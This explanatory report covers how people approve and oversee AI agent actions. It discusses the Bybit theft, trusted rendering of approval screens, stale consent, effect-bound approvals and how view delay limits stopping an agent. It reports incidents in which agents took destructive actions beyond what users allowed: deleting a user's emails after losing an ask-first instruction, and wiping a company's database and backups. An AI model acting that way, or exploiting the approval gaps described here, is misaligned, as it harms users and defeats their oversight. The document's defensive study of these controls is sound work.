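On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 400,000 units of ether and a related currency from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Bybit (2025) valued the loss at more than $1.5 billion, but other estimates start at about $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government.

Bybit kept the money in a "cold wallet", an account for long-term storage. At least three authorised people had to sign every payment from it, using a web application called Safe{Wallet}. Every two or three weeks the company moved some ether to an account for daily withdrawals. The transfer planned for that day was about 13,000 ether, according to the news site CriptoNoticias. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve it, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times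 article republished in the Oman Observer.

Zhou signed last, with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key and has its own screen. He therefore had two views of the transaction:

| | What it contained |
|---|---|
| The web page | The planned transfer, with the correct address |
| The screen of Zhou's signing device | A block of code, with no clear destination |
| The request that the signers authorised | An instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet |

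All the signers saw the same misleading page, according to a post by Zhou in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). After the third signature, the new program gave the thieves control of the whole account. About half an hour later, Zhou learned that the ether was gone.

Reports differ on how closely he had looked at the device. CriptoNoticias reports that he said he had checked the code, but not in full detail. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he acknowledged not verifying the data on the device at all.

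A closer look at the request might not have saved the money. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) compared how a common browser wallet and a more capable signing device would display the planned request and the altered one. Both requests consisted mostly of long strings of characters. The most important difference was that the altered request had a 1 instead of a 0 in a field called "operation", which meant that Bybit's wallet would run another program's code with the wallet's own powers. An expert could have caught this, and Rivas and colleagues think that reviewing that field and the attached data could have prevented the theft. But Bybit had signed a legitimate request with the same 1 on 14 January, so a signer who noticed it might still have approved.

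The web page therefore misrepresented the request, while the device received the true request but showed it in a form that hardly anyone could read. Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three signers relied on the same page. That page came from another company, and Bybit later reported that two outside investigators had found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's own systems. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the Safe{Wallet} team described a "disguised malicious transaction" and promised to lead an effort to make transactions easier to verify.

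Ledger's *Beyond the Quorum* (2025) argues that the company's newer product would have shown the unfamiliar address and the unusual type of operation on the device itself. Ledger has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is sound on what a device can display, because a device can show the data it is about to sign regardless of what the web page shows. But the term Ledger proposes to display, "DELEGATECALL", would have helped only signers who knew what it meant.

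### Generating the screen from the action

In many agent systems, the software that proposes an action also writes the description that the overseer reads. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose that for an approval to protect anyone, someone who takes over the agent must be unable to produce it, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that the software executes. An overseer who has read only the agent's description can't knowingly commit to an exact action. This matters even if the agent isn't hostile, since its description of a planned action can be wrong for the same reasons as its reports on finished work.

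The remedy is trusted rendering, in which software outside the agent's control generates the screen from the proposed action. Suppose the lamp shop lets its agent request refunds through the gateway that holds the card company's key. A customer bought three lamps with a discount code and has returned one. The lamp's full price is $50, but the customer paid $40. The agent uses the faulty refund code and requests $50. If the agent writes the approval screen, the employee might see this:

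```
Refund the customer for one returned lamp (order 5127).
```

The sentence is true but doesn't include the amount. With trusted rendering, the gateway first puts the request into a standard form:

```
{"action": "refund", "amount_cents": 5000, "card": "ending 4417",
 "currency": "USD", "item": "desk lamp", "order": 5127, "quantity": 1}
```

Whether the agent writes "$50", "50.00 USD" or "5000 cents", the gateway stores the same line. It refuses a request with a field it doesn't recognise, since it wouldn't know how to display that field. A fixed template then turns the stored line into a screen:

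```
REFUND $50.00 to the card ending 4417
Order 5127: desk lamp, quantity 1
Customer paid for this item: $40.00 (order database, read 15:02:10)

Written by the agent, not checked:
"Refund the customer for one returned lamp."
```

The screen still shows the agent's explanation, which may help the employee understand the purpose of the refund. But the explanation has its own labelled box, and the agent can't add anything to the lines above it. The gateway also keeps the stored line for use when the refund runs, in case something changes after the approval.

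The third line of the screen shows the price, which isn't part of the requested action. The gateway looked it up in a database that the agent can't edit, and the screen shows when. Without this line, the screen would still accurately show a $50 refund, but an employee who didn't remember the discount would see nothing wrong with it. A template should include such facts when a correct action and a mistaken one would otherwise look equally reasonable.

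Different actions must also produce different screens. If the template showed only the customer's name, refunds to two people called Anna Smith would look identical, so the template also shows the order and the card. But a difference that a program can detect may be too small for a person to notice. The two Bybit requests looked different, since one had a 0 where the other had a 1. A better template would have translated the 1 into words, such as "run another program with full control of this wallet".

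In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of harmful requests when shown generated screens, compared with 30% when shown the agent's own descriptions. But they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study didn't test human approvers. A model can process every line on a screen, but an employee who has already approved dozens of refunds that day may read only the first. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent's descriptions left out what an approver needed, but it doesn't show how many bad refunds the shop's employee would catch.

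### When an exact screen is unreadable

An obvious objection to exact displays is that people can't read them. Six months after the theft, the security company Trail of Bits compared several ways to display a request to exchange one digital currency for another. These examples come from Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025):

| Display | Example | What the signer has to do |
|---|---|---|
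| Digest | 64 characters beginning 3b812a5c | Compare it with a digest from another computer |
| Named fields | amountIn: 500000000000000000, amountOutMin: 800000000 | Know the units and convert them |
| Sentence | "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" | Read it, and trust whoever wrote the template |

A digest is exact but doesn't show what the action does, so it is useful only for comparison with a digest from a source the signer trusts. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers make this comparison byte by byte, using a separate, secure computer. In a later article, the company calls cross-checking on several devices unrealistic for most users, because a rigorous check takes several minutes per transaction. Both can be right, because an exchange can spend ten minutes checking a transfer worth millions of dollars, but the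 lamp shop's employee can't do that for every refund. The employee should leave the comparison to software, as with the preview page.

Named fields are easier to read than a digest, but people can still make mistakes with them. The same article leaves out three zeros when it repeats one of its example values, which would turn 800 units of a currency into 0.8.

The sentence is by far the easiest to read, but somebody has to write a template for each kind of action, which has been slow work. By June 2025, fewer than 200 applications had their own display software for Ledger devices, and many of those were simple wallets. EIP-7730, the standard that Trail of Bits recommends, replaces this software with a short file that lists which fields to show and how to label them. Ledger's security team reviews each file for hidden or misleading information before it goes into a shared registry. This arrangement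 closely resembles Scheibelhofer's certified stylesheets.

A readable template can omit something important without any sign of it on the screen. The sample template in the article shows the currency the user pays and the one they receive, but not any currencies the exchange passes through in between. That omission is probably harmless, because the screen includes the most the user can pay and the amount they will receive. A template that left out the recipient would look just as tidy, but the user could lose everything. Reviewers therefore need to check, for each missing field, whether a different value could change who gets the money, how much they get, or what the software deletes.

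Commands are harder to display than payments. A coding agent may ask to run "./release.sh", which is exact and short but doesn't show what the script does. If the screen shows all 300 lines of the script, few employees will read them. A language model could summarise the script, but it could omit an important detail, as summaries of agents' messages sometimes do.

For some long actions, ordinary software can write a summary that covers everything. Suppose the shop's agent wants to delete 3,000 files. A full list is unreadable, and an excerpt with the first ten names would probably miss an unusual one. The gateway could instead group the files by folder:

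```
DELETE 3,000 files
2,999 in "old-previews"
1 in "customer-orders"
```

The employee can't see every name, but the groups add up to the total, and the one file that deserves attention has its own line.

Another solution is to limit what the agent can request. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the company needed, and that a simpler one, limited to transfers, could have produced readable requests. The shop could likewise replace the release script with a tool that does only one thing, which is to put a program with a given digest live. The screen would then need only a few lines to show the whole action:

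```
PUT LIVE: payment service, program 5c1e, built from commit 9b07
REPLACES: program 2fd8, live since 3 October
```

Narrow tools make the agent less flexible. If the refund tool handles only one item and one card, the agent can't refund a customer who split the payment between two cards, and an employee has to do it. The shop may also want to keep a general command tool for unusual repairs. When a request has no template, the gateway can follow Scheibelhofer's rule and either refuse it or show the full command under the heading "effects unknown". If the employee sees that heading several times a day for the same kind of task, that task is worth writing a template for.

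## Whether an approval still fits the action when it runs

At 15:02 the lamp shop's employee approves a $40 refund for order 5127, and the screen shows every detail correctly. The agent has other work to finish and doesn't send the refund until 15:30. In between, the customer phones the shop, and a colleague refunds the $40 by hand. The customer gets the money twice, although the approval was sensible and the agent did exactly what the employee allowed.

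Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". Someone checks a fact, but the fact changes before a program acts on that check.

### The file-name race

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic example from operating systems to introduce the same problem in agents. Suppose a program with full access to a computer saves a report for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to "report.txt", then opens the file by that name and writes to it. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file after the check but before the program opens it, the program overwrites the password file. The check was correct for the original file, but the name now points to a different one.

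There are two standard remedies. The program can open the file first, then check and write through the open file, which stays the same file even if someone reassigns the name. Or it can use an atomic operation, which checks and acts in one step so that nothing else can happen partway through.

An agent that uses a web browser looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then acts on whatever the page has become. Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state of the page when the agent looks and s_u for its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the thing that action a refers to in state s, such as a button or a price. The fault occurs when

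s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

A page can change after an agent chooses an action, so the same action may have a different effect when it runs. On the Forbes home page, for example, an agent may decide to click on a spot that continues an article. If an advertisement loads over that spot before the click, the click opens the advertisement.

### Ten browser agents

To measure the problem, Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a set of nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule while an agent plans. They added five real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets, and tested ten open-source agents.

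| What changes | Example | Agents that acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears on top of the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 decides to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes choose a button by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they hit whatever has moved there. Choosing by identity doesn't help when only the ticket's price has changed, because the "buy" button is still the right button.

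Some of the real-website cases are less worrying than the totals suggest. In two of them, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and its answer counts as a fault if the price has moved since the agent read it. An agent that needs ten seconds to answer will often fail such a test without doing any harm.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. While the agent plans, the browser records changes to the page's content and to the size of its visible elements. If the record contains any changes just before the agent acts, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. All 14 cases produced a fault without the check, but none did in ten runs each with it. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change made no difference.

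The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. An attacker could still try to change the page between the check and the action, but that gap is about 0.13 seconds, compared with about ten seconds of planning before. If planning is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 15 seconds, the attacker's best chance is 0.13 divided by 5, or 2.6%. In practice, 2 of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the change came at a fixed time, and 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random one.

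The check also cancels actions when the page changes in ways that don't matter, such as a new advertisement at the bottom. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they counted only misdirected actions, so their results don't show how much legitimate work the check would interrupt.

The gap can also lie between two steps of a task. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting, and found that 56 relied on something staying the same between two tool calls. Merging the two calls into a single tool reduced the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.

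### Stale consent

When a person does the checking, the gap between the check and the action can last minutes or hours. Suppose the lamp shop flags orders that need attention. At 14:00 the agent asks to "refund all flagged orders". The employee looks through the 12 flagged orders, all for lamps that arrived broken, and approves. At 14:30 a fraud filter flags another 28 orders as suspicious. At 15:00 the agent runs the command and refunds all 40.

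The command is identical to the one the employee approved. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this failure stale consent and identifies several ways it can arise. In the shop, the system searched for flagged orders again and found more. Consent also goes stale if a command messages "the support team" and someone has since added members to that list, or if it deploys the "latest" program and "latest" now refers to a newer program. A command may also omit a value, such as the refund amount, that the service fills in only when the command runs.

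The grounds for an approval can disappear even when the action stays the same. In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague's signature. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior colleague's signature.

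### Five ways to bind an approval

How much damage a change can do depends on what the approval covers. For the flagged orders, the shop could choose any of these:

| The approval covers | What the employee has allowed | Result at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The session | Anything the agent's tools can do until the session ends | 40 refunds |
| The tool | Any use of the refund tool | 40 refunds |
| The arguments | The exact command "refund all flagged orders" | 40 refunds |
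| The state version | That command, as long as the order database hasn't changed | No refunds, and the same if the only change was a new sale |
| The effect | 12 refunds, each with an order, an amount and a card | The gateway stops and asks about the other 28 |

Approving a whole session or tool is convenient, but it is weak evidence that the overseer agreed to any particular action. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, warns that software can take such an approval, given for a search, and reuse it for a money transfer. Requiring approval of the exact arguments would prevent that, but it would not have prevented the 28 extra refunds.

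Products have had both kinds of problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that the makers have since fixed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In one, a user approved a plugin at a specific commit, but the product could install the newest version of a branch with the same name. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something had changed. For example, a user's approval to run a script still worked after someone had rewritten the script. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur.

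Many developers build agents with frameworks that leave this check to them. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of two widely used frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rechecking whether the approval or the outside world has changed. OpenAI's framework looks up the decision when the tool runs and ties it to a fingerprint of the arguments. This would catch a changed command, but not a change outside the arguments, such as a changed list of orders.

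### Dry run, approval and recheck

EffectGuard, the system proposed in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, binds an approval to the effect. In the lamp shop it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes "refund all flagged orders".
2. The gateway does a dry run, which works out what the command would change without changing anything. It finds 12 refunds.
3. The employee sees the 12 refunds and approves them.
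4. Immediately before execution, the gateway works out the effect again and compares it with the approved one.
5. If the new effect contains nothing outside the approved one, the gateway carries it out. Otherwise it stops.

An approval still fits if R ⊆ A, where A is the set of approved changes and R is the set the command would make now. If the command would now issue 40 refunds, some of them are not in A, so the gateway requests approval again. If a colleague has already dealt with two of the orders, R contains only ten refunds, all of them in A, and the gateway can proceed without another request. Each change includes its amount, so a refund that has risen from $40 to $50 doesn't count as approved.

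The researchers tested this on 1,377 actions proposed by language models in four simulated settings. When the approval covered the session, the tool or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) were unsafe and had a broader effect than the user had approved, compared with none under EffectGuard. The settings were designed to study changing data, so the 7.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

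Snapshot locking, which ties an approval to the state when it was given, also prevented every unsafe effect. But it blocked actions whose effect had not grown, while EffectGuard blocked none of those. Another option is to replace the command's arguments with concrete values before the approval, such as 12 order numbers instead of "all flagged orders". This worked well where it could be done, but that was only 49.0% of cases. Some unsafe effects still got through when a name pointed to something new or the service filled in a missing value.

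Tools that take concrete values caused far fewer problems than tools that take a search or a name whose target can change. The lamp shop could therefore require order numbers in every refund request. It would still need the recheck, because otherwise it would refund an order on the fixed list even if the customer had since found the missing lamp part and withdrawn the complaint.

The subset test can allow harmful changes, because doing less than the employee approved isn't always safe. Suppose the employee approves copying 12 customer records to a new database and deleting them from the old one. If two records can no longer be copied, the remaining changes are ten copies and 12 deletions. All of them are in A, but carrying them out would destroy two records. The gateway needs to track which changes belong together and block the deletion of any record it hasn't copied.

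### The same rule in older systems

Banks in the European Union have to bind approvals in a similar way. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank's software generates a code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must tell the customer the amount and the recipient, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. The bank may also accept each code only once.

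For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the listed recipients. Read literally, this rule would allow someone to swap the amounts of a $30 payment to one supplier and a $300 payment to another, since neither the total nor the list would change. Large batches are also hard to display. According to one question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a file may contain thousands of account numbers, and according to another, it is impractical to make the customer aware of every recipient. An employee who has to approve 3,000 refunds would have the same problem, so the lamp shop should bind the approval to the full list even if the screen shows it in groups.

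Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other cloud services from a written description, can save a plan of the changes it would make for someone to review and apply later. It also keeps a record of what it has set up, and gives each new version of that record a higher number. The saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on. If the current number is different, Terraform does not apply the plan and reports that it is stale.

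The number covers only Terraform's own record, so if an engineer changes a server by hand after the review, the number stays the same and the plan passes. The check can also refuse a plan for no apparent reason. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on a forum run by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, the user kansberry reported that Terraform rejected the plan from one of two simultaneous runs even though the other run had changed nothing. The reply explained the numbering, but by that explanation Terraform should have accepted the plan.

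Code review works on the same principle. On GitHub, where many developers share and review code, a project can turn on a setting that dismisses existing approvals when someone adds commits to a proposal. With that setting on, if the lamp shop's agent edits its refund code after approval, it needs a new approval before it can merge the code.

A web service can apply the rule to a single change by using the same version tags that let a browser check whether its copy is current. The agent sends "set order 5127 to refunded, if its tag is still v7", and the service refuses if the tag has changed. Because the service compares the tag and makes the change in one step, no other change to the order can happen in between.

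### Binding a confirmation to what the person saw

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these bindings. The system checks every tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If a rule requires a customer's confirmation, the system ties that confirmation to the action, its arguments, the order or account, the details shown to the customer, and a digest of the data on which the permission depends. Each confirmation can be used only once. The agent has to ask again if any of these changes or if someone withdraws the confirmation.

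The researchers tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents carried out at least 33 tool calls that the rules forbid without LeanGuard and none with it, while the share of tasks they completed fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across two versions of the test, including 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

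These results are more informative about missing confirmations than outdated ones. No real customers took part, either. A language model simulated the confirmation screen, and Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes produced false confirmations. The proofs can't rule that out, because they assume that a recorded confirmation is genuine.

### When the overseer changes their mind

Suppose the employee approves a refund at 14:00, notices a mistake at 14:20 and clicks "withdraw". The order hasn't changed, so its version tag still matches and a conditional write would go through. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a service that held approvals and a separate one that held the data:

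| Check before the change | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| The data's version tag only | The change went through | The change went through |
| Read both services again, then write | Refused | The change went through |
| Get a single-use pass from the approval service, which the write uses up | Refused | Refused |

The outcome was the same in all 15 runs of each combination. The pass works because the approval service issues it only if the approval still stands, and only for that exact change. A gap remains because the agent can use a pass until it expires, even if the employee withdraws the approval just after the service issues the pass. A pass that lasts one second is therefore safer than one that lasts ten, though on a slow network more of the short passes may expire unused.

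Telling the agent about the withdrawal also helps. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an approval or some other condition changed while the agent was working. Each model did 36 runs without notice of this and 36 with it, covering two such changes in each of 18 tasks. Notice reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised change from 25 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 30 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still made 15 unauthorised changes with notice, mostly because it had submitted its change before the notice could reach it. An approval can always be withdrawn after the agent last checks it, so the service that makes the change also has to check that the approval still holds.

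### Effects that nobody can simulate

A dry run can predict only the effects that the software can calculate in advance. Terraform sometimes can't determine a value until it applies the plan. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* gives an example in which the plan shows changes to two resources, but only one changes. That plan overstates the effect, which is safer than understating it. But a script that downloads its instructions when it runs could do anything, and a dry run wouldn't show it.

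*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that carries out a task on a shadow copy of the data, holds back outgoing effects such as messages, and checks the combined result before making anything final. The shop could run an unpredictable script this way and compare the actual changes with what the employee had approved. This doesn't work if the script needs a live answer from another company, such as the card company, because the shop can't copy that company's systems.

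An overseer can also approve a limit instead of an exact effect. Payment firms face this problem when the final price isn't known when the customer approves the payment, which is common in travel. According to The Payments Association's *Let's talk about Strong Customer Authentication*, the UK's financial regulator proposed letting the final price exceed the approved one by up to 20% without a new approval. The shop's employee could similarly allow "up to 15 refunds, at most $600 in total". But an agent with a fault in its refund code may use up the whole allowance every time.

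A dry run of one action also doesn't show what several actions do together. Suppose the employee approves exporting customers' addresses to a shared folder, and an hour later approves giving a supplier access to that folder. Each request is reasonable by itself, but together they give the supplier the addresses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that traces where the data came from and shows what the next step would do in combination with earlier ones. In a test, reviewers who used this screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who had the same evidence in a log. The test was small, so the difference in approvals was uncertain.

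### Harmless changes

A recheck can also refuse too much. Each unnecessary refusal leads to another request, and overseers who get too many requests stop reading them. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore evaluates a recheck by the share of actions it lets through when the approval is no longer valid and the share it lets through when the approval is still valid. A gateway that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

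Whether an approval is still valid when the agent acts depends heavily on what the approval covers. Suppose the shop makes a sale every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the agent acts 30 minutes after an approval. If the approval is tied to the version of the whole order database, it stays valid only if there are no sales in that time, which has a probability of e^(−3), or 5%. If it is tied to the 12 orders alone, and each of those changes about once in ten days, it stays valid 97.5% of the time.

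Santos-Grueiro saw the same effect in tests. Checks based on a counter for a whole service refused nine harmless cases that checks limited to the relevant facts allowed. An agent's own work can even invalidate an approval. In one test, a person had approved two changes for version 7 of a record, and all five models sent them together. The first change created version 8, so the protected system refused the second.

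*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reports that requiring an exact match with an approved list of actions lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points. A loss that large is a good argument for EffectGuard's subset test, which allows harmless differences.

Narrowing the check has its own risk, though. If the shop's approval covers only the 12 orders, it will survive a change to the refund policy. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts an approval depends on, and any fact they forget goes unchecked. When the gateway does have to ask again, it can at least make the question short:

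```
You approved 12 refunds at 14:00.
28 orders have been added since then. The first 12 are unchanged.
[Refund the 12]  [Review the 28]
```

### After the last check

If the orders and the approvals are in one database, the shop can close the gap completely by checking the approval and recording the refund in a single atomic transaction. It can't do this for the card payment itself, because the card company won't let the shop's gateway freeze the card company's systems. Jiang and colleagues face the same obstacle in browsers and suggest that browser makers add a command that acts only if a stated condition still holds.

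Where some delay is unavoidable, software can estimate how long an approval will last. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network of sensors. No attacker was involved, but between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later. Their remedy compares the distance to a limit with the recent speed of change:

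time left = distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step.

Suppose the shop allows refunds only while its account holds at least $5,000. If the balance is $5,600 and has been falling by $50 a minute, an approval should stay valid for about 12 minutes, so the gateway shouldn't rely on it for a transfer that takes 20 minutes. In the simulations, this rule reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of that reduction may come from blocking more actions, and the rule would fail if there were a sudden large withdrawal.

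One approval can still lead to two refunds, even if the check happens at exactly the right moment. If the gateway sends a refund and the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the refund may or may not have gone through, and sending it again may pay the customer twice. Tong and colleagues treat the approval as used until the outcome is known, and allow a replacement only after confirming that the original had no effect and can't still arrive late. In 80 test runs with two outside services, including the payment company Stripe, this produced no duplicates. The lamp shop's gateway should likewise check with the card company whether the refund for order 5127 went through before trying again. If it gets no answer, it should show the refund as "outcome unknown" and leave it to the employee to find out.

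## How much delay oversight can tolerate

The gateway's checks protect the lamp shop only from actions that pass through the gateway. For other actions, the employee has to notice a mistake and stop the agent while it is running. If the employee's view of the agent's work is out of date, they will do this later. Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the mistake does lasting damage.

### The argument against old views

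Overseers act on what a view shows, so they can't respond to a mistake before it appears on the screen. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so there are more changes before their intervention takes effect. Some of those changes can't be undone. If all of this is true, oversight fails when

view delay + decision time + stopping time > time to irreversible harm.

The view delay runs from the agent's mistake until it appears on the overseer's screen. The decision time runs from then until the overseer orders a stop. The stopping time runs from that order until the agent's last action ends. The time to irreversible harm is also measured from the mistake.

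Suppose the shop lets its agent process a pile of returns without approval. The agent sends a refund every two seconds, and because of the discount bug, each one is $10 too high. The first wrong refund appears on the log screen 30 seconds after the agent sends it, the employee takes 20 seconds to understand it and click "stop", and the agent stops 5 seconds later. In those 55 seconds the agent sends 27 more refunds and overpays another $270.

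The 30 seconds may be an average. If the screen refreshes every 40 seconds and each reading takes 10 seconds to arrive, a mistake appears after 30 seconds on average but can take up to 50, in which case 37 more refunds go out. The shop should plan for the worst case if a few extra actions could be serious.

### Which delay to reduce

| Change | Total delay | Further wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 seconds | 27 |
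| View delay falls from 30 to 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 17 |
| Decision time falls from 20 to 10 seconds | 45 seconds | 22 |
| Stopping time falls from 5 seconds to 1 | 51 seconds | 25 |

Cutting a second from any of the three delays has the same effect. The view delay is the largest here, and the shop may be able to reduce it just by changing a setting. But if the employee is at lunch for 40 minutes when the first wrong refund appears, the agent sends 1,227 more, and the faster screen only reduces that to 1,217. An alarm on the employee's phone would help far more.

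Long waits are common in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier part of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the later part. With waits this long, refreshing the page 20 seconds sooner makes no difference, as long as the reviewer reloads it before starting.

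Sometimes an overseer can see what an agent is doing but can't stop it quickly enough. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched an OpenClaw agent delete her emails and couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer it was on, according to her post, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She had told the agent to ask before acting, but it reportedly lost that instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A stop button that worked from her phone would have helped her, but a faster view of the agent's actions would not have.

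Subagents can also keep working after the main agent stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the main agent pass the shutdown signal on to them, and that each have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. The shop should therefore measure stopping time up to when the last subagent stops.

Some harm happens too quickly for an overseer to stop it, however current their view. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with its backups. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The hosting company's system didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*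 reports. The lamp shop's employee, who needs 25 seconds to decide and stop the agent, would have been too late even with an instant view. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but only after a 30-hour outage, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent consults a person after an irreversible action.

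### Controlling a distant arm

Since the 1960s, engineers have studied how people act on delayed views, because operators controlling mechanical arms in space from Earth would see each movement late. A signal takes five to six seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon and back by relay satellite.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested people on a simple task and found that, under certain conditions, their performance without a delay predicted how long they would need with one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reports that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again. The completion time is then roughly the time without a delay plus the delay multiplied by the number of waits. For example, a task that takes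 ten seconds without a delay and involves six waits takes about 31 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) confirmed this pattern with a more flexible arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate over a peg while watching video that was 3.5 seconds old. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay most affected the final positioning, which required the greatest precision. The sample was small, but the result agrees with Ferrell's.

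Waiting works because a mechanical arm stays where it is. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, found that participants began to move and pause when delays exceeded 1.5 seconds, which took longer but kept their movements accurate. When the researchers made them keep to a set pace, so they couldn't pause, accuracy tended to fall substantially above 1.5 seconds, and some couldn't finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

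An agent that keeps working while its overseer reads is closer to the paced condition. To use move-and-wait, the shop would have the agent send ten refunds and then stop until the employee has seen the results. The 1.5-second limit doesn't apply here, because it is for hand movements that a person continually corrects by eye. An agent's overseer makes fewer decisions, and each involves more reading.

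### Taking over from a self-driving car

Research on partly automated cars measures how long people take to intervene when they haven't been in control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Average times in the literature range from 0.87 seconds, for drivers braking at a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, for drivers who had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies found an average of about 3 seconds.

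Drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, or if the car alerted them by sound or vibration. A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times.

Alarms probably help with agents too, since an overseer doing other work can easily miss a new line on a log screen. A warning from two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), probably also applies. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, they point out that averages hide people who take much longer, and that collisions come from such outliers. Their analysis also measured only how fast drivers took over, not how well they then drove.

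The 3-second figure doesn't apply here because a driver can see the road and already knows how to brake, while the shop's employee may have to work out which of 200 commands caused a wrong refund. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a closer comparison. People without a software background took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 requests from a simulated assistant, described in everyday language, or about 8 seconds each. Eight seconds is probably still too low an estimate for technical work, and many of those quick decisions were poor.

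### Work that can be undone

One objection to the argument is that most of an agent's work is reversible. If the agent edits code on its own branch, the employee can look at it the next morning and restore the old version. An outdated view then leads only to wasted work, though the waste may be considerable. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance of 30 correct steps in a row is 21%.

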